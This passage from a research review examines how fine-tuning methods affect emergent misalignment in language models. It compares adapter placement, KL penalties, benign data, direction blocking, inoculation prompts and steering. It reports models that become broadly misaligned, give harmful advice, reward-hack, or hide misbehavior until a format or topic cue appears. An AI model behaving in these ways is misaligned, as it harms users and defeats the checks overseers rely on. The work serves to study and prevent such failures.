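*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) compared adapters on the first 14 layers of a 28-layer model with adapters on all of its layers. The idea came from a group of AI agents, and the researchers then repeated the experiment with five animals and three seeds per condition. These are the rates at rank 128:

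| Animal | Before training | Adapters on all layers | Adapters on first 14 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5.7% | 4.4% | 30.2% |
| Eagle | 1.1% | 2.8% | 64.8% |
| Owl | 0.3% | 1.1% | 24.0% |
| Bear | 7.1% | 9.2% | 33.7% |
| Dragonfly | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.0% |

The preference spread much more when training could not change the later layers. For cats, it peaked at 47.6% with adapters on the first eight layers and fell to 25.9% with the first 16. Halving the number of trainable layers thus made the preference spread more, as the claim about capacity would predict. But the same result would follow if early layers favor spread and later layers give training another way to fit the numbers. Comparing the first 14 layers with the last 14 would help separate these explanations.

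The experiment also doesn't compare models that learned to predict the number sequences (the in-domain task) equally well. The gap between early-layer and all-layer adapters might shrink if each had its own tuned learning rate and enough training data. The agents had found that the trait spread most at an intermediate rank, the same pattern Cundy found for insecure code, but *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* cites follow-up work by Feng in which this pattern disappeared once each rank had both.

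Training only the early layers is not always enough to transfer a behavior. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tried to transfer a preference for pandas to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that handles images and text. Training adapters in all language layers increased the preference, but training only the first language layer lowered it by 2.6 percentage points. In earlier experiments on text-only models, training the first layer was enough.

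### Attention and MLP matrices

Each layer contains attention matrices, which control what information a token draws from earlier tokens, and MLP (or feed-forward) matrices, which process each token separately. Most experiments on emergent misalignment train both. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), for instance, puts rank-32 adapters on all seven matrices in each layer. Mukherjee and colleagues also put their adapters on every linear matrix, so their results can't separate the effect of training attention matrices from that of training MLP matrices.

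For ordinary learning, the MLP matrices matter more than the attention matrices. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the MLP matrices alone did about as well as adapters on everything, while adapters on attention alone did clearly worse. Parameter count did not explain the difference, because in Llama 3.1 8B, rank-256 attention adapters with about 250 million parameters still did worse than rank-128 MLP adapters with about 240 million. The same ordering appeared in a mixture-of-experts model and in reinforcement learning on mathematics. These experiments measured loss and reward, not how broadly a trained behavior spreads.

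Removing parts of a trained adapter gives similar results. When Ward and colleagues removed all attention parts of their rank-one reasoning adapters, the model still scored above the original model. Without the MLP parts, it scored below the original on one of three tests and poorly on the others. However, the parts were trained together, so removing one kind may hurt performance more than never training it.

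*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) comes closer to measuring side effects, because it checked how much reasoning ability models lost when trained to be safer. Adapters on the MLP matrices alone gave about the same trade-off between safety and reasoning as adapters on both MLP and attention matrices. Within the MLP, adapting only the up matrix worked best, and adapting only the down matrix was noticeably worse. Middle layers gave a better trade-off than early or late ones. But reasoning is a separate skill from the trained behavior, so a method that preserves it could still spread safe or unsafe behavior widely.

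Attention carries part of emergent misalignment, at least in one small model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on a different kind of bad advice, with adapters on both attention and MLP matrices. An attention layer has several heads, which gather information in different ways. In each trained model, they picked the five heads that moved activations most toward the misalignment direction and replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's.

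| Training data | Misaligned before replacement | Five selected heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, so disturbing those layers in general is not the cause. But the experiment doesn't show that training attention alone would produce misalignment. A head's output depends on its input as well as its weights, and changes to earlier MLP matrices alter that input. Replacing the head's output removes the effects of changes to both its weights and its input. The test also used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

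No study appears to have measured how broadly a behavior spreads after training only the attention matrices or only the MLP matrices. A fair comparison would train each kind of adapter separately on bad medical advice at many learning rates, then compare their out-of-domain rates at equal in-domain rates. It would also choose ranks that give both kinds the same number of parameters. In Qwen2.5-32B, MLP adapters have three times as many parameters as attention adapters of the same rank, so a rank-8 MLP adapter should be compared with a rank-24 attention adapter.

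## Penalties and benign data as ways to force a narrow solution

Training only the last layers makes unsafe behavior spread less, but it still spreads. A more direct approach is to change what training minimizes, so that a broad solution has a higher loss than a narrow one. Experimenters do this by mixing ordinary, well-behaved examples into the data or by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

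The factor λ sets how much the penalty counts.

### What each method penalizes

A KL penalty compares the output probabilities of the model in training with those of the original model. If the new model gives token i probability pᵢ and the original gives it qᵢ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart.

A KL penalty for differing from the original model favors a narrow solution, without opposing the task, when it is computed on prompts outside the task. Suppose the task is to give bad medical advice. On non-medical prompts, a narrow solution changes nothing and has a penalty of zero, while a broad one has a positive penalty. On medical prompts, any model that has learned the task must differ from the original, so a penalty there discourages learning the task. It also doesn't distinguish a broad solution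 from a narrow one, because both give the same medical answers.

A strong enough penalty on the training examples prevents the model from learning the behavior at all, instead of keeping it narrow. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proposes weighting each example's KL term by β and its task loss by 1 − β, with a higher β for riskier examples. As β approaches 1, the task loss loses its influence and the KL term keeps the model's output on that example unchanged. The model then doesn't learn the harmful behavior even in-domain.

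Benign data mixing acts on other prompts, and one version of it is a KL penalty in another form. With the two models swapped, the divergence can be split into two parts:

Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) = Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ − Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ

The first sum, Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, doesn't depend on the new model. The second, −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ, is the average training loss on tokens sampled from the original model. So if the original model writes the benign answers, training on them has the same effect, on average, as a KL penalty on those prompts.

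Other penalties act on the weights and ignore the outputs. In full fine-tuning, weight decay pulls the model's weights toward zero, which is not where they started. In adapter training, it shrinks A and B, whose product is the whole update, so it pulls the model back toward the original. An L2-SP penalty does the same for full fine-tuning by adding

λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ stands for all the weights and θ₀ for their starting values. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) draws the same distinction for image models between distance from zero and distance from the starting weights.

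A weight penalty limits the size of the update but not where its effects appear. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) makes this point about models that lose old facts while learning new ones. The penalty restrains every change equally, whether or not the change interferes with an old fact. A KL penalty restrains changes in the model's outputs. It can also protect facts outside the examples it is computed on, because related facts share internal representations. If the same holds for behavior, a KL penalty on medical prompts might reduce the trained behavior's spread to other prompts.

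### A comparison on four harmful datasets

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defenses that a company could use when customers fine-tune its models through an online service. They trained rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the main runs on the 32B version. The harmful data were the original insecure code and three sets of subtly bad advice about law, medicine and computer security. The medical set is not the one Drake and Eberstadt used. Each run used 5,400 training examples.

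The eight standard questions, asked in three formats, measured general misalignment, and 30 held-out questions from the same dataset measured the in-domain rate. GPT-4o-mini judged all the answers, using the usual thresholds for alignment and coherence.

Their KL penalty compares the two models on the training data itself. They also tested a feature-space penalty called LDIFS, which adds λ times the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer. For benign data mixing, they added examples from WildGuardMix, a collection of mostly synthetic requests and answers. An addition of 5% is only 270 examples. These are the results for the 7B model on two of the datasets:

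| Defense | General, medical | In-domain, medical | General, code | In-domain, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 51.73% | 4.01% | 51.60% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% | 0.38% | 25.69% |
| Feature-space penalty, λ = 1 | 20.21% | 51.27% | 3.64% | 52.98% |
| 5% random benign data | 4.42% | 52.00% | 0.58% | 51.69% |
| 5% benign data, answers by the original model | 4.50% | 54.03% | 0.79% | 54.10% |
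| 5% selected benign data | 1.48% | 52.35% | 0.30% | 52.80% |

Benign data left the in-domain rate unchanged and cut general misalignment by at least three-quarters, while the KL penalty cut both rates. The row with answers by the original model is the closest thing here to a KL penalty on other prompts, and it shows no weakening of the trained behavior. One would expect this difference between penalizing the task and penalizing its side effects.

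The KL penalty did more than weaken learning, however. On the probit scale that Mukherjee and colleagues used, a line through the untrained model and the undefended medical model gives a general rate of about 12% when the in-domain rate is 35.8%. The model with the KL penalty was at 1.6%. Weaker penalties allow a more direct comparison:

| λ | General, medical | In-domain, medical | General, code | In-domain, code |
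|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75% | 51.73% | 4.01% | 51.60% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% | 1.08% | 52.50% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% | 0.54% | 50.23% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% | 0.38% | 25.69% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% | 0.04% | 7.46% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 0.79% | 0.04% | 5.68% |

At λ = 0.03 the in-domain rates hardly changed, but general misalignment fell by about half after medical training and by almost seven-eighths after code training. Incoherent answers complicate the medical comparison, because the penalty also reduced them in-domain, from 32% to 20%, and some of them may have been bad advice too garbled to count as misaligned. But the medical solution would still look narrower if every incoherent answer counted as misaligned, since the in-domain rate would fall only from 84% to 73%, while the general rate would fall from 31% to 13%.

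Every row comes from a rank-32 adapter on the same matrices, so the adapter can represent a much narrower solution than the one it reaches by default. Limited capacity therefore can't explain why ordinary adapter training on these datasets produces broad misalignment. The standard loss does little to favor the narrow solution, and a few hundred ordinary examples are enough to change that. A much smaller adapter might still lack the capacity, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison at rank one.

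For insecure code, part of the reduction in misaligned answers may be unrelated to the harmful data. The model trained on secure code gave misaligned answers to the general questions 1.34% of the time, more often than models trained on insecure code with either the KL penalty at λ = 0.03 or benign data. These defenses therefore seem to remove some side effects of fine-tuning on code in general.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run. The legal advice results give some idea of how much the figures might vary, since the paper reports general misalignment at λ = 0.1 as 2.21% in one table and 2.96% in another. This difference is small compared with the 25.29% without a defense, but it is too large for the figures to be used to rank defenses that differ by one or two points.

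The feature-space penalty had almost no effect at any strength λ from 0.01 to 1. It also did not slow in-domain learning, so it was probably too weak to constrain the model. Testing whether penalizing activations can produce a narrow solution would require a much larger λ.

### The arithmetic task that the KL penalty blocked

A defense applied to every customer's data must also let the model learn harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues built a test for this called OpSwap, in which the model simplifies arithmetic expressions whose operators have changed meaning. If + and × swap meanings, 4 + 2 equals 8, and (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10.

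| Training | Ordinary operators | + and × swapped | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No defense | 37.0% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| KL penalty | 48.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5% selected benign data | 37.1% | 36.1% | 38.5% |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped operators. This task is harder than bad medical advice, probably because the divergence formula penalizes most heavily the answers to which the original model gives almost no probability, even if they are harmless. If the original model gives a harmful medical phrase a probability of 10%, raising that to 90% produces a divergence of about 1.8. If it gives "8" a probability of 0.01% after "4 + 2 =", raising that to 90% produces a divergence of about 8.0.

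But this can't be the whole explanation. In the invented arithmetic case, the penalty at λ = 0.1 adds 0.8 to the total loss, while learning the answer lowers the task loss by 9.1, so the model should still learn it. The penalty's effective weight may have been larger than λ. For example, if the training code sums the divergence over all the tokens in an answer but averages the task loss over them, the penalty grows with the length of the answer. The paper's formula doesn't specify whether each term is summed or averaged, so its values of λ may not carry over to other setups.

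Two other tests were less discouraging. On reading questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model trained with the KL penalty scored 44.6%, slightly above the 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, unpenalized training raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a KL penalty, accuracy after training was 87.7% at λ = 0.1 and 61.3% at λ = 1. The penalty can therefore be harmless or prevent the model from learning the task, depending on the task and on λ.

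### Choosing the benign examples

The selected benign data in the comparison came from a score based on loss. For each candidate example, Kaczér and colleagues computed the average loss per token of its answer under the original model, L_aligned, and under several models they had deliberately misaligned, whose average is L_misaligned. The score is

(L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

A high score means that misaligned models assign the good answer a much lower probability than the original model does, so training on that example should push hardest against the broad solution. If the loss is 1.5 for the misaligned models and 1.0 for the original, the score is about 0.5. If the losses are 2.2 and 2.0, it is about 0.1. The small constant ε keeps short, easy answers from dominating. Without it, losses of 0.03 and 0.01 would give a score of 2, even though they differ by only 0.02.

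None of the misaligned models had been trained on the dataset under test. When that dataset was insecure code, the models had been trained on medical, legal and security advice, so the method doesn't need an example of the harmful data it is meant to counter.

Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Training on these refusals made the model answer ordinary questions incoherently more often, so the team filtered out answers that opened with words such as "sorry" or "cannot". Using 50% random benign data also raised the medical model's rate of incoherent answers to general questions, from 11% to 30%, while with selected and filtered data the rate was 12%.

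The 32B results are less favorable to selection:

| 32B model, medical data | General | In-domain |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 35.42% | 64.33% |
| 5% random | 11.33% | 59.13% |
| 5% selected, refusals kept | 16.74% | 60.80% |
| 5% selected, refusals removed | 7.89% | 59.20% |
| 20% selected, refusals removed | 1.17% | 58.80% |

Selecting benign data without the filter did worse than choosing it at random. Selecting with the filter did better than random on medicine and code but slightly worse on law and security, though every figure comes from one run. At 32B, the amount of benign data seems to matter more than how the team chose it. With 5% benign data, the general rate was about five times the 7B model's, so a proportion that works on one model may be too small for another.

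The choice of harmful examples can matter as much. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of a harmful dataset produced up to 60% misalignment, while training on another selected 5% produced only 20%. It also concludes from Kaczér and colleagues' results that no method perfectly preserves the narrow misbehavior while preventing broad misbehavior.

### Penalties on the weights

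Weight decay had little effect on breadth in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments. Varying it from 0 to 0.1 on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct changed the slopes of the fitted lines by at most 0.13 within any test domain.

Weight decay in this range barely constrains fine-tuning, though. For a weight of 0.02, a decay of 0.1 moves the weight by 0.1 × 0.02 × η = 0.002η at each step, where η is the learning rate. An Adam step can move it by about η, or 500 times as much. Raising the learning rate doesn't change this ratio, because both movements scale with η. We therefore can't tell from the similar slopes what a strong pull toward the original weights would do.

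Drake and Eberstadt applied a stronger pull. They suspected that full fine-tuning might keep insecure coding narrow only because its updates are so large. If so, an L2-SP penalty that forced a smaller update should bring out the broad misalignment seen with adapters. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at four strengths:

| λ | 0 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment | 0.12% | 0.75% | 0.62% | 1.12% |

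Across the sweep, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to 0%, and the share of coherent answers rose from 59% to 99%. The penalty changed the model, but broad misalignment stayed near 1% or below. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the size of the update doesn't explain why the behavior stays narrow.

A model that has stopped writing insecure code is weak evidence for this, because it has learned neither a broad nor a narrow solution. The informative runs use a penalty strong enough to shrink the update but weak enough to leave the skill intact. Even the drop in insecure code is hard to interpret, because the secure-code control had produced insecure code at a similar rate, 9.7%. The penalty may mostly have stopped the model from answering in code. That would also explain the small rise in misalignment, from one answer in 800 to nine, because more answers were coherent enough to count.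 Each penalty strength was tested with only one seed.

According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution. An L2-SP penalty would then make misalignment broader. For example, if a broad solution has an update of length 1 and an equally good narrow one has an update of length 3, the penalty adds λ to the loss of the broad solution and 9λ to that of the narrow one. Drake and Eberstadt saw no such effect on insecure code, but they describe Soligo's comparison of training methods as using overt data and a 14B model, so the two results don't directly conflict. Testing several L2-SP strengths on bad medical advice, and reporting the in-domain rate at each, would test the claim more directly.

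### Whether a narrow solution lasts

Kaczér and colleagues also report Soligo and colleagues' finding that the KL defense is fragile, because misalignment returns after brief training without the penalty. This report relies on that summary for both of Soligo and colleagues' findings because their paper is marked as not to be used here. The summary gives no rates or step counts.

A short calculation shows when one should expect this. At a minimum of the total loss, the gradients of the task loss L and the penalty P cancel:

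∇L + λ∇P = 0, so −∇L = λ∇P

If the penalty is then removed, training moves the weights along −∇L, the direction that increases the penalty fastest. With a KL penalty on other prompts, the model's behavior on those prompts would change first. The exception is a narrow solution that leaves behavior on those prompts completely unchanged. In that case P is at its lowest possible value and its gradient is zero, so the gradient of L must also be zero and the weights would not move. A return of misalignment therefore suggests that the penalty was still constraining the model, although real fine-tuning usually stops before reaching any minimum.

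Full fine-tuning on insecure code caused almost no broad misalignment, even without a penalty. If those models learned to write insecure code at all, full fine-tuning may have found a narrow solution that doesn't need a penalty.

A narrow solution produced with benign data could be fragile in the same way, since removing the data also changes the loss. Kaczér and colleagues don't report what happens when a defended model trains further on harmful examples alone. Counting the steps until misalignment returns in a model defended by benign data and in one defended by a KL penalty would show which narrow solution is more durable.

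### Misbehavior that depends on context

A solution can also look narrow because the test questions are too unlike the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. They asked the eight standard questions twice, once plainly and once with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

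| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even 10% benign data almost eliminated misalignment on the plain questions, but it returned when the format changed slightly. These averages cover three training seeds per mixture, or six at some proportions, so they are better supported than most results on defenses. With only 5% insecure code, the models still gave some misaligned answers under the coding prompt.

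The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, the team trained the models on recipes. Between 10% and 30% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

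This kind of solution fits neither definition well. It isn't broad, because the model behaves normally in most contexts. But when the cue is present, the model gives harmful advice and endorses extreme views on subjects unrelated to code or fish, so it has learned more than to write insecure code. Benign examples seem to teach the model when to misbehave without limiting what the misbehavior includes. They have the same role as the sentences without a trigger in De Schamphelaere's rank-one experiments, where an adapter that responded everywhere had a higher loss. Any feature that separates the harmful examples from the benign ones can become the cue, and conversations differ from code in both format and purpose.

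Benign data may not be necessary to force a narrow solution. *Semantic Containment* trained three families of open models on harmful examples with triggers and no benign examples. Baseline misalignment rates of 9.5% to 23.5% still dropped, which suggests that a consistent cue in the harmful data can be enough.

Training on benign data after the harmful data left much less conditional misalignment than mixing the two did. GPT-4o trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave 0.41% misaligned answers under the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without that prompt. In a mixture, the harmful examples keep reinforcing the behavior in its own context, whereas later benign training can overwrite it. Later benign training may also overwrite the insecure coding itself, which would make the model safer but not narrower.

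Dubiński and colleagues point out that the best defense in Kaczér's comparison is a form of data mixing and may hide misalignment in the same way. Kaczér's general questions come in three formats, but the paper reports only an average over them, which could hide a high rate of misalignment in one format. Researchers could check by asking the medical model the standard questions in the style of a patient's letter.

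Dubiński's group did not test KL penalties. The nearest evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its answers are scored. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), even the weakest KL penalty cut the hacking rate from 41.8–54.7% to at most 0.7%, except under a prompt labeled "Pro-hack", where the rate was 7.6% at the weakest penalty and lower at stronger ones. Larger penalties mainly reduced accuracy. A prompt that invites hacking is a much stronger cue than a Python template, so this result doesn't show that KL penalties leave hidden misbehavior, as benign mixing does.

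## What happens when the shared direction is blocked during training

KL penalties and benign data can make a low-rank adapter learn a narrower solution, but they don't explain why it learns the broad one by default. One explanation is that moving along the misalignment direction is an easy way to lower the loss, because the model already has that direction and training only needs to strengthen it. If so, a model trained with the direction blocked should learn the behavior another way and end with a narrow solution. If the behavior still spreads just as far, either the explanation is wrong or the direction is only one of several ways training can produce the broad behavior.

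### How much the direction lowers the loss

Drake and Eberstadt measured the incentive toward misalignment directly in the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B, before any fine-tuning. Let L(ε) be the loss on the training answers after they add ε times the misalignment direction to the model's activations. The loss slope is the derivative of L at ε = 0. A negative slope means a small push toward misalignment makes the training answers more likely.

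The slope was −0.52 on insecure code, −0.37 on secure code and about zero for a random direction of the same length. Moving along the direction therefore lowers the loss on insecure code, as the explanation requires. But the slope on secure code is about 70% as large, and adapters trained on secure code hardly moved along the direction. Most of the slope seems to come from something both kinds of code share, so its size alone can't predict whether a model will become misaligned. Pushing the model away from the direction clearly raised the loss, while pushing toward it left the loss about the same or somewhat lower. Part of the slope may therefore reflect a rise in loss from moving away rather than a drop from moving closer.

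They repeated the measurement on fully fine-tuned models, using each model's own training data:

| Training data | Size of the loss slope after full fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The two columns rise together, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Drake and Eberstadt call the result tentative.

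A slope near zero after training can mean either that the direction doesn't matter to the task or that training has already moved the model as far along it as is useful, since the slope is also zero at a minimum of the loss. Pushing the trained model along the direction can distinguish the two. For insecure code, pushing it either way changed the loss by at most 0.01, so the direction had become almost irrelevant. This check is needed because the 7B model trained on bad medical advice had a slope of only 0.013, although about 24% of its answers were misaligned.

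### Whether the direction causes misbehavior

Blocking the direction makes sense only if it causes misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt's transplant of the direction into another model suggests that it does. The recipient had never seen the harmful data, so any misalignment had to come from the added vector. They sampled 2,000 answers per condition:

| Recipient | Misalignment direction added | Random direction added | Nothing added |
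|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71 misaligned | 18 | 11 |
| Model trained on secure code | 67 misaligned | 1 | 3 |

The base model's misaligned answers were spread over all eight questions. The average rate of 2.83% given earlier comes from repeating the transplant with directions from three other training seeds. A fourth seed produced too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction.

The opposite test removed the direction from only one band of layers in a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which cut misalignment from 21% to 10%. Removing it from every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but made the model less coherent. Removing a random direction had no such effect. Neither did removing the direction from the insecure-code model, which fits the earlier finding that the datasets produce different directions.

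### Training without the direction

Both tests changed a model while it was answering questions. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) instead removed directions during training, a method they call concept ablation fine-tuning. If d is a direction of length 1 and h is the vector of activations, the model continues its computation with

h′ = h − (d·h)d

Later layers receive the same h′ however much of the direction d the earlier layers produce, so strengthening d at that point can't lower the loss. After training, the experimenters stop removing d and test the model normally. Drake and Eberstadt report that this method reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct.

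Casademunt's group had to inspect many candidate directions to decide which to remove. Drake and Eberstadt removed only the misalignment direction while training rank-32 adapters on insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. Across all answers, the rates were 1.6% and 4.4%, or about 13 and 35 answers out of 800.

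The model trained without the misalignment direction also wrote slightly less insecure code, 8.0% compared with 10.4%. This weaker learning is unlikely to explain the whole drop in misalignment, because on a line with the slope of 0.63 used in earlier examples, it would lower the prose rate only from 5.1% to about 4.2%. But each condition had only one training run, and one of the study's ordinary rank-32 adapters had reached 0.4% without any intervention. Casademunt's larger reductions make the effect more likely to be real.

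About a third of the misalignment remained, perhaps because a single estimated direction doesn't cover every route to it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, blocked 20 directions instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, on layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They kept features that made the original model misaligned when strengthened and made a misaligned model better when reversed. During adapter training, they penalized changes in these features only in the harmful direction. For a feature z that misalignment raises, the penalty is

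λ·max(0, z_new − z_original)²

After ordinary training on bad financial advice, 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned. The penalty cut this to 21% at λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from other training data. Averaged over six datasets, a penalty of intermediate strength reduced misalignment by 93%, while the in-domain rate fell by about 4% of its original value. Most of these datasets contain bad advice, so blocking also works when the training data isn't covert.

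When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs with the penalty still in place, misalignment gradually returned. This happened even when they froze all layers after the 20th, so changes to later layers weren't needed to work around the penalty. They found new features in layer 20 that could control misalignment, and blocking these as well kept the misalignment rate lower. Training therefore seems to produce broad misalignment through the shared features first, but it can later do so in other ways.

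### Inoculation prompts

Another way to remove the incentive is to use a training prompt that makes the harmful answers more likely. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and left it out at test time. If the instruction raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 20%, the loss on that answer falls from 4.6 to 1.6 before any weights change. Making the model malicious in general then reduces the loss by less.

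This effect can be selective. In a simpler experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish in all capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals.

The effect of an inoculation prompt depends on its meaning. An instruction that mentioned the flaws in the code reduced misalignment, while a similarly worded one that didn't mention them had no such effect. In another experiment, a Qwen model first learned that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation prompt against Spanish, though a matching prompt for a character who used capitals worked less well. The inoculation account also explains why the educational version of the insecure-code data caused so little misalignment on plain questions, since its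 requests gave a reason for the insecure answers.

Drake and Eberstadt used such an educational prompt with rank-32 adapters. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 0.0% in the instruct model, and movement along the misalignment direction fell almost to zero. But the share of the model's code that was insecure also fell, from 27.8% to 9.7%, so the prompt weakened the trained behavior, at least when the model was tested without it.

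Kaczér and colleagues provide a better comparison because their in-domain rates hardly changed. In their 7B model, an "evil" prompt cut general misalignment from 19.75% to 9.75% after medical training and from 4.01% to 1.92% after code training, while in-domain rates stayed between 51% and 54%. The prompt therefore narrowed both solutions, but by less than the best benign data did.

An inoculated model may still misbehave in contexts that resemble its training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models against data that had led them to identify as Hitler. Misaligned answers fell from 11% to 2% without a system prompt, but reached 13% with some other prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring the behavior back more strongly when their activations are closer to those of the inoculation context. As with benign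 data mixing, plain test questions can make the learned behavior look narrower than it is.

### Adding the direction and subtracting it

Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed preventive steering, which adds the undesirable direction to a model's activations during training and leaves it out afterward. As Kaczér and colleagues describe the method, one finds the direction by comparing the original model's activations under an "evil" system prompt and a helpful one, so no misaligned model is needed. They tested it on rank-32 adapters in the 7B model, with one run per figure:

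| Training data | General, ordinary training | General, direction added | In-domain, ordinary training | In-domain, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01% | 0.08% | 51.60% | 51.28% |
| Medical advice | 19.75% | 0.17% | 51.73% | 29.67% |
| Legal advice | 25.29% | 1.00% | 22.73% | 3.93% |
| Security advice | 26.25% | 1.75% | 16.83% | 6.17% |

Blocking the shared direction gave a nearly ideal result for insecure code. The model learned the trained behavior as well as before, and its general misalignment was no higher than the untrained model's. A rank-32 adapter can therefore learn insecure code without using the shared direction or becoming broadly misaligned. With bad advice, the in-domain rates fell too, perhaps because giving harmful advice depends partly on the same direction. The medical solution still became narrower, since weaker learning alone would have left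 general misalignment at about 11%, assuming the same slope of 0.63.

Preventive steering can also affect behavior other than its target. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data that made it invent facts. Adding the hallucination direction during training left hallucination at 77% but cut compliance with harmful requests on one test from 72% to 4%. This made the model safer in this case, but it shows that the direction also influenced refusals. Chen and Arditi's post *follow up experiments on preventative steering* reports a smaller drawback when teaching the same model 1,000 new facts. Steering kept hallucination at its original level, but the model answered 79% of questions about the facts correctly, compared with 93% after ordinary training.

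Drake and Eberstadt instead subtracted the misalignment direction while fully fine-tuning a 7B model on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds. The increase was at least 23 percentage points in every seed. Subtracting random directions of the same size gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the misalignment direction.

The reasoning behind preventive steering also explains this result, which may seem to contradict the success of blocking. Let m be the amount of the misalignment direction that the model itself produces, and suppose the training data fit best when later layers receive an amount m*. If the experimenters add an amount c during training, later layers receive m + c, so training moves m toward m* − c. When they stop adding c, the model has less of the direction than ordinary training would have given it. If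 they instead subtract c during training, m moves toward m* + c, and the model ends up with more of the direction.

| During training | Amount later layers receive | Amount training moves the model toward |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | m | m* |
| Add c | m + c | m* − c |
| Subtract c | m − c | m* + c |
| Remove the direction | 0 | No target, because m doesn't affect the loss |

For example, if m* = 2 and c = 2, ordinary training leaves the model at 2, training with the direction added leaves it at 0, and training with the direction subtracted leaves it at 4. The results also vary with the amount of steering, as this predicts. In one seed, misalignment was 24.0% without steering, 37.8% with moderate subtraction and 51.2% with twice as much subtraction.

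The same arithmetic explains another of Drake and Eberstadt's results. When they added the direction while fully fine-tuning the 7B model on insecure code, the model became no more misaligned than when they added a random direction. They take this as evidence that broad misalignment involves more than movement along one direction. But adding the direction during training should reduce misalignment afterward, as in preventive steering, so we would expect this result whether or not they are right.

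They also conclude that removing the direction works for covert data but can backfire for overt data. Their experiment doesn't show this, because it subtracted a fixed amount of the direction instead of removing it. The model can learn to offset a fixed subtraction by producing more of the direction, but producing it has no effect if all of it is removed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked misalignment features successfully on several kinds of bad advice, although they used adapters and a penalty. Nobody seems to have tested removal during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, where the distance-and-capacity account predicts broad misalignment even without a limit on capacity.

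## Why limited capacity might favor features the model already has

Blocking the misalignment direction during training makes the trained behavior spread less, so the direction is one route to broad misbehavior. The claim that low-capacity updates favor this route needs a longer argument, with four premises:

1. The model already has a feature that lowers the training loss.
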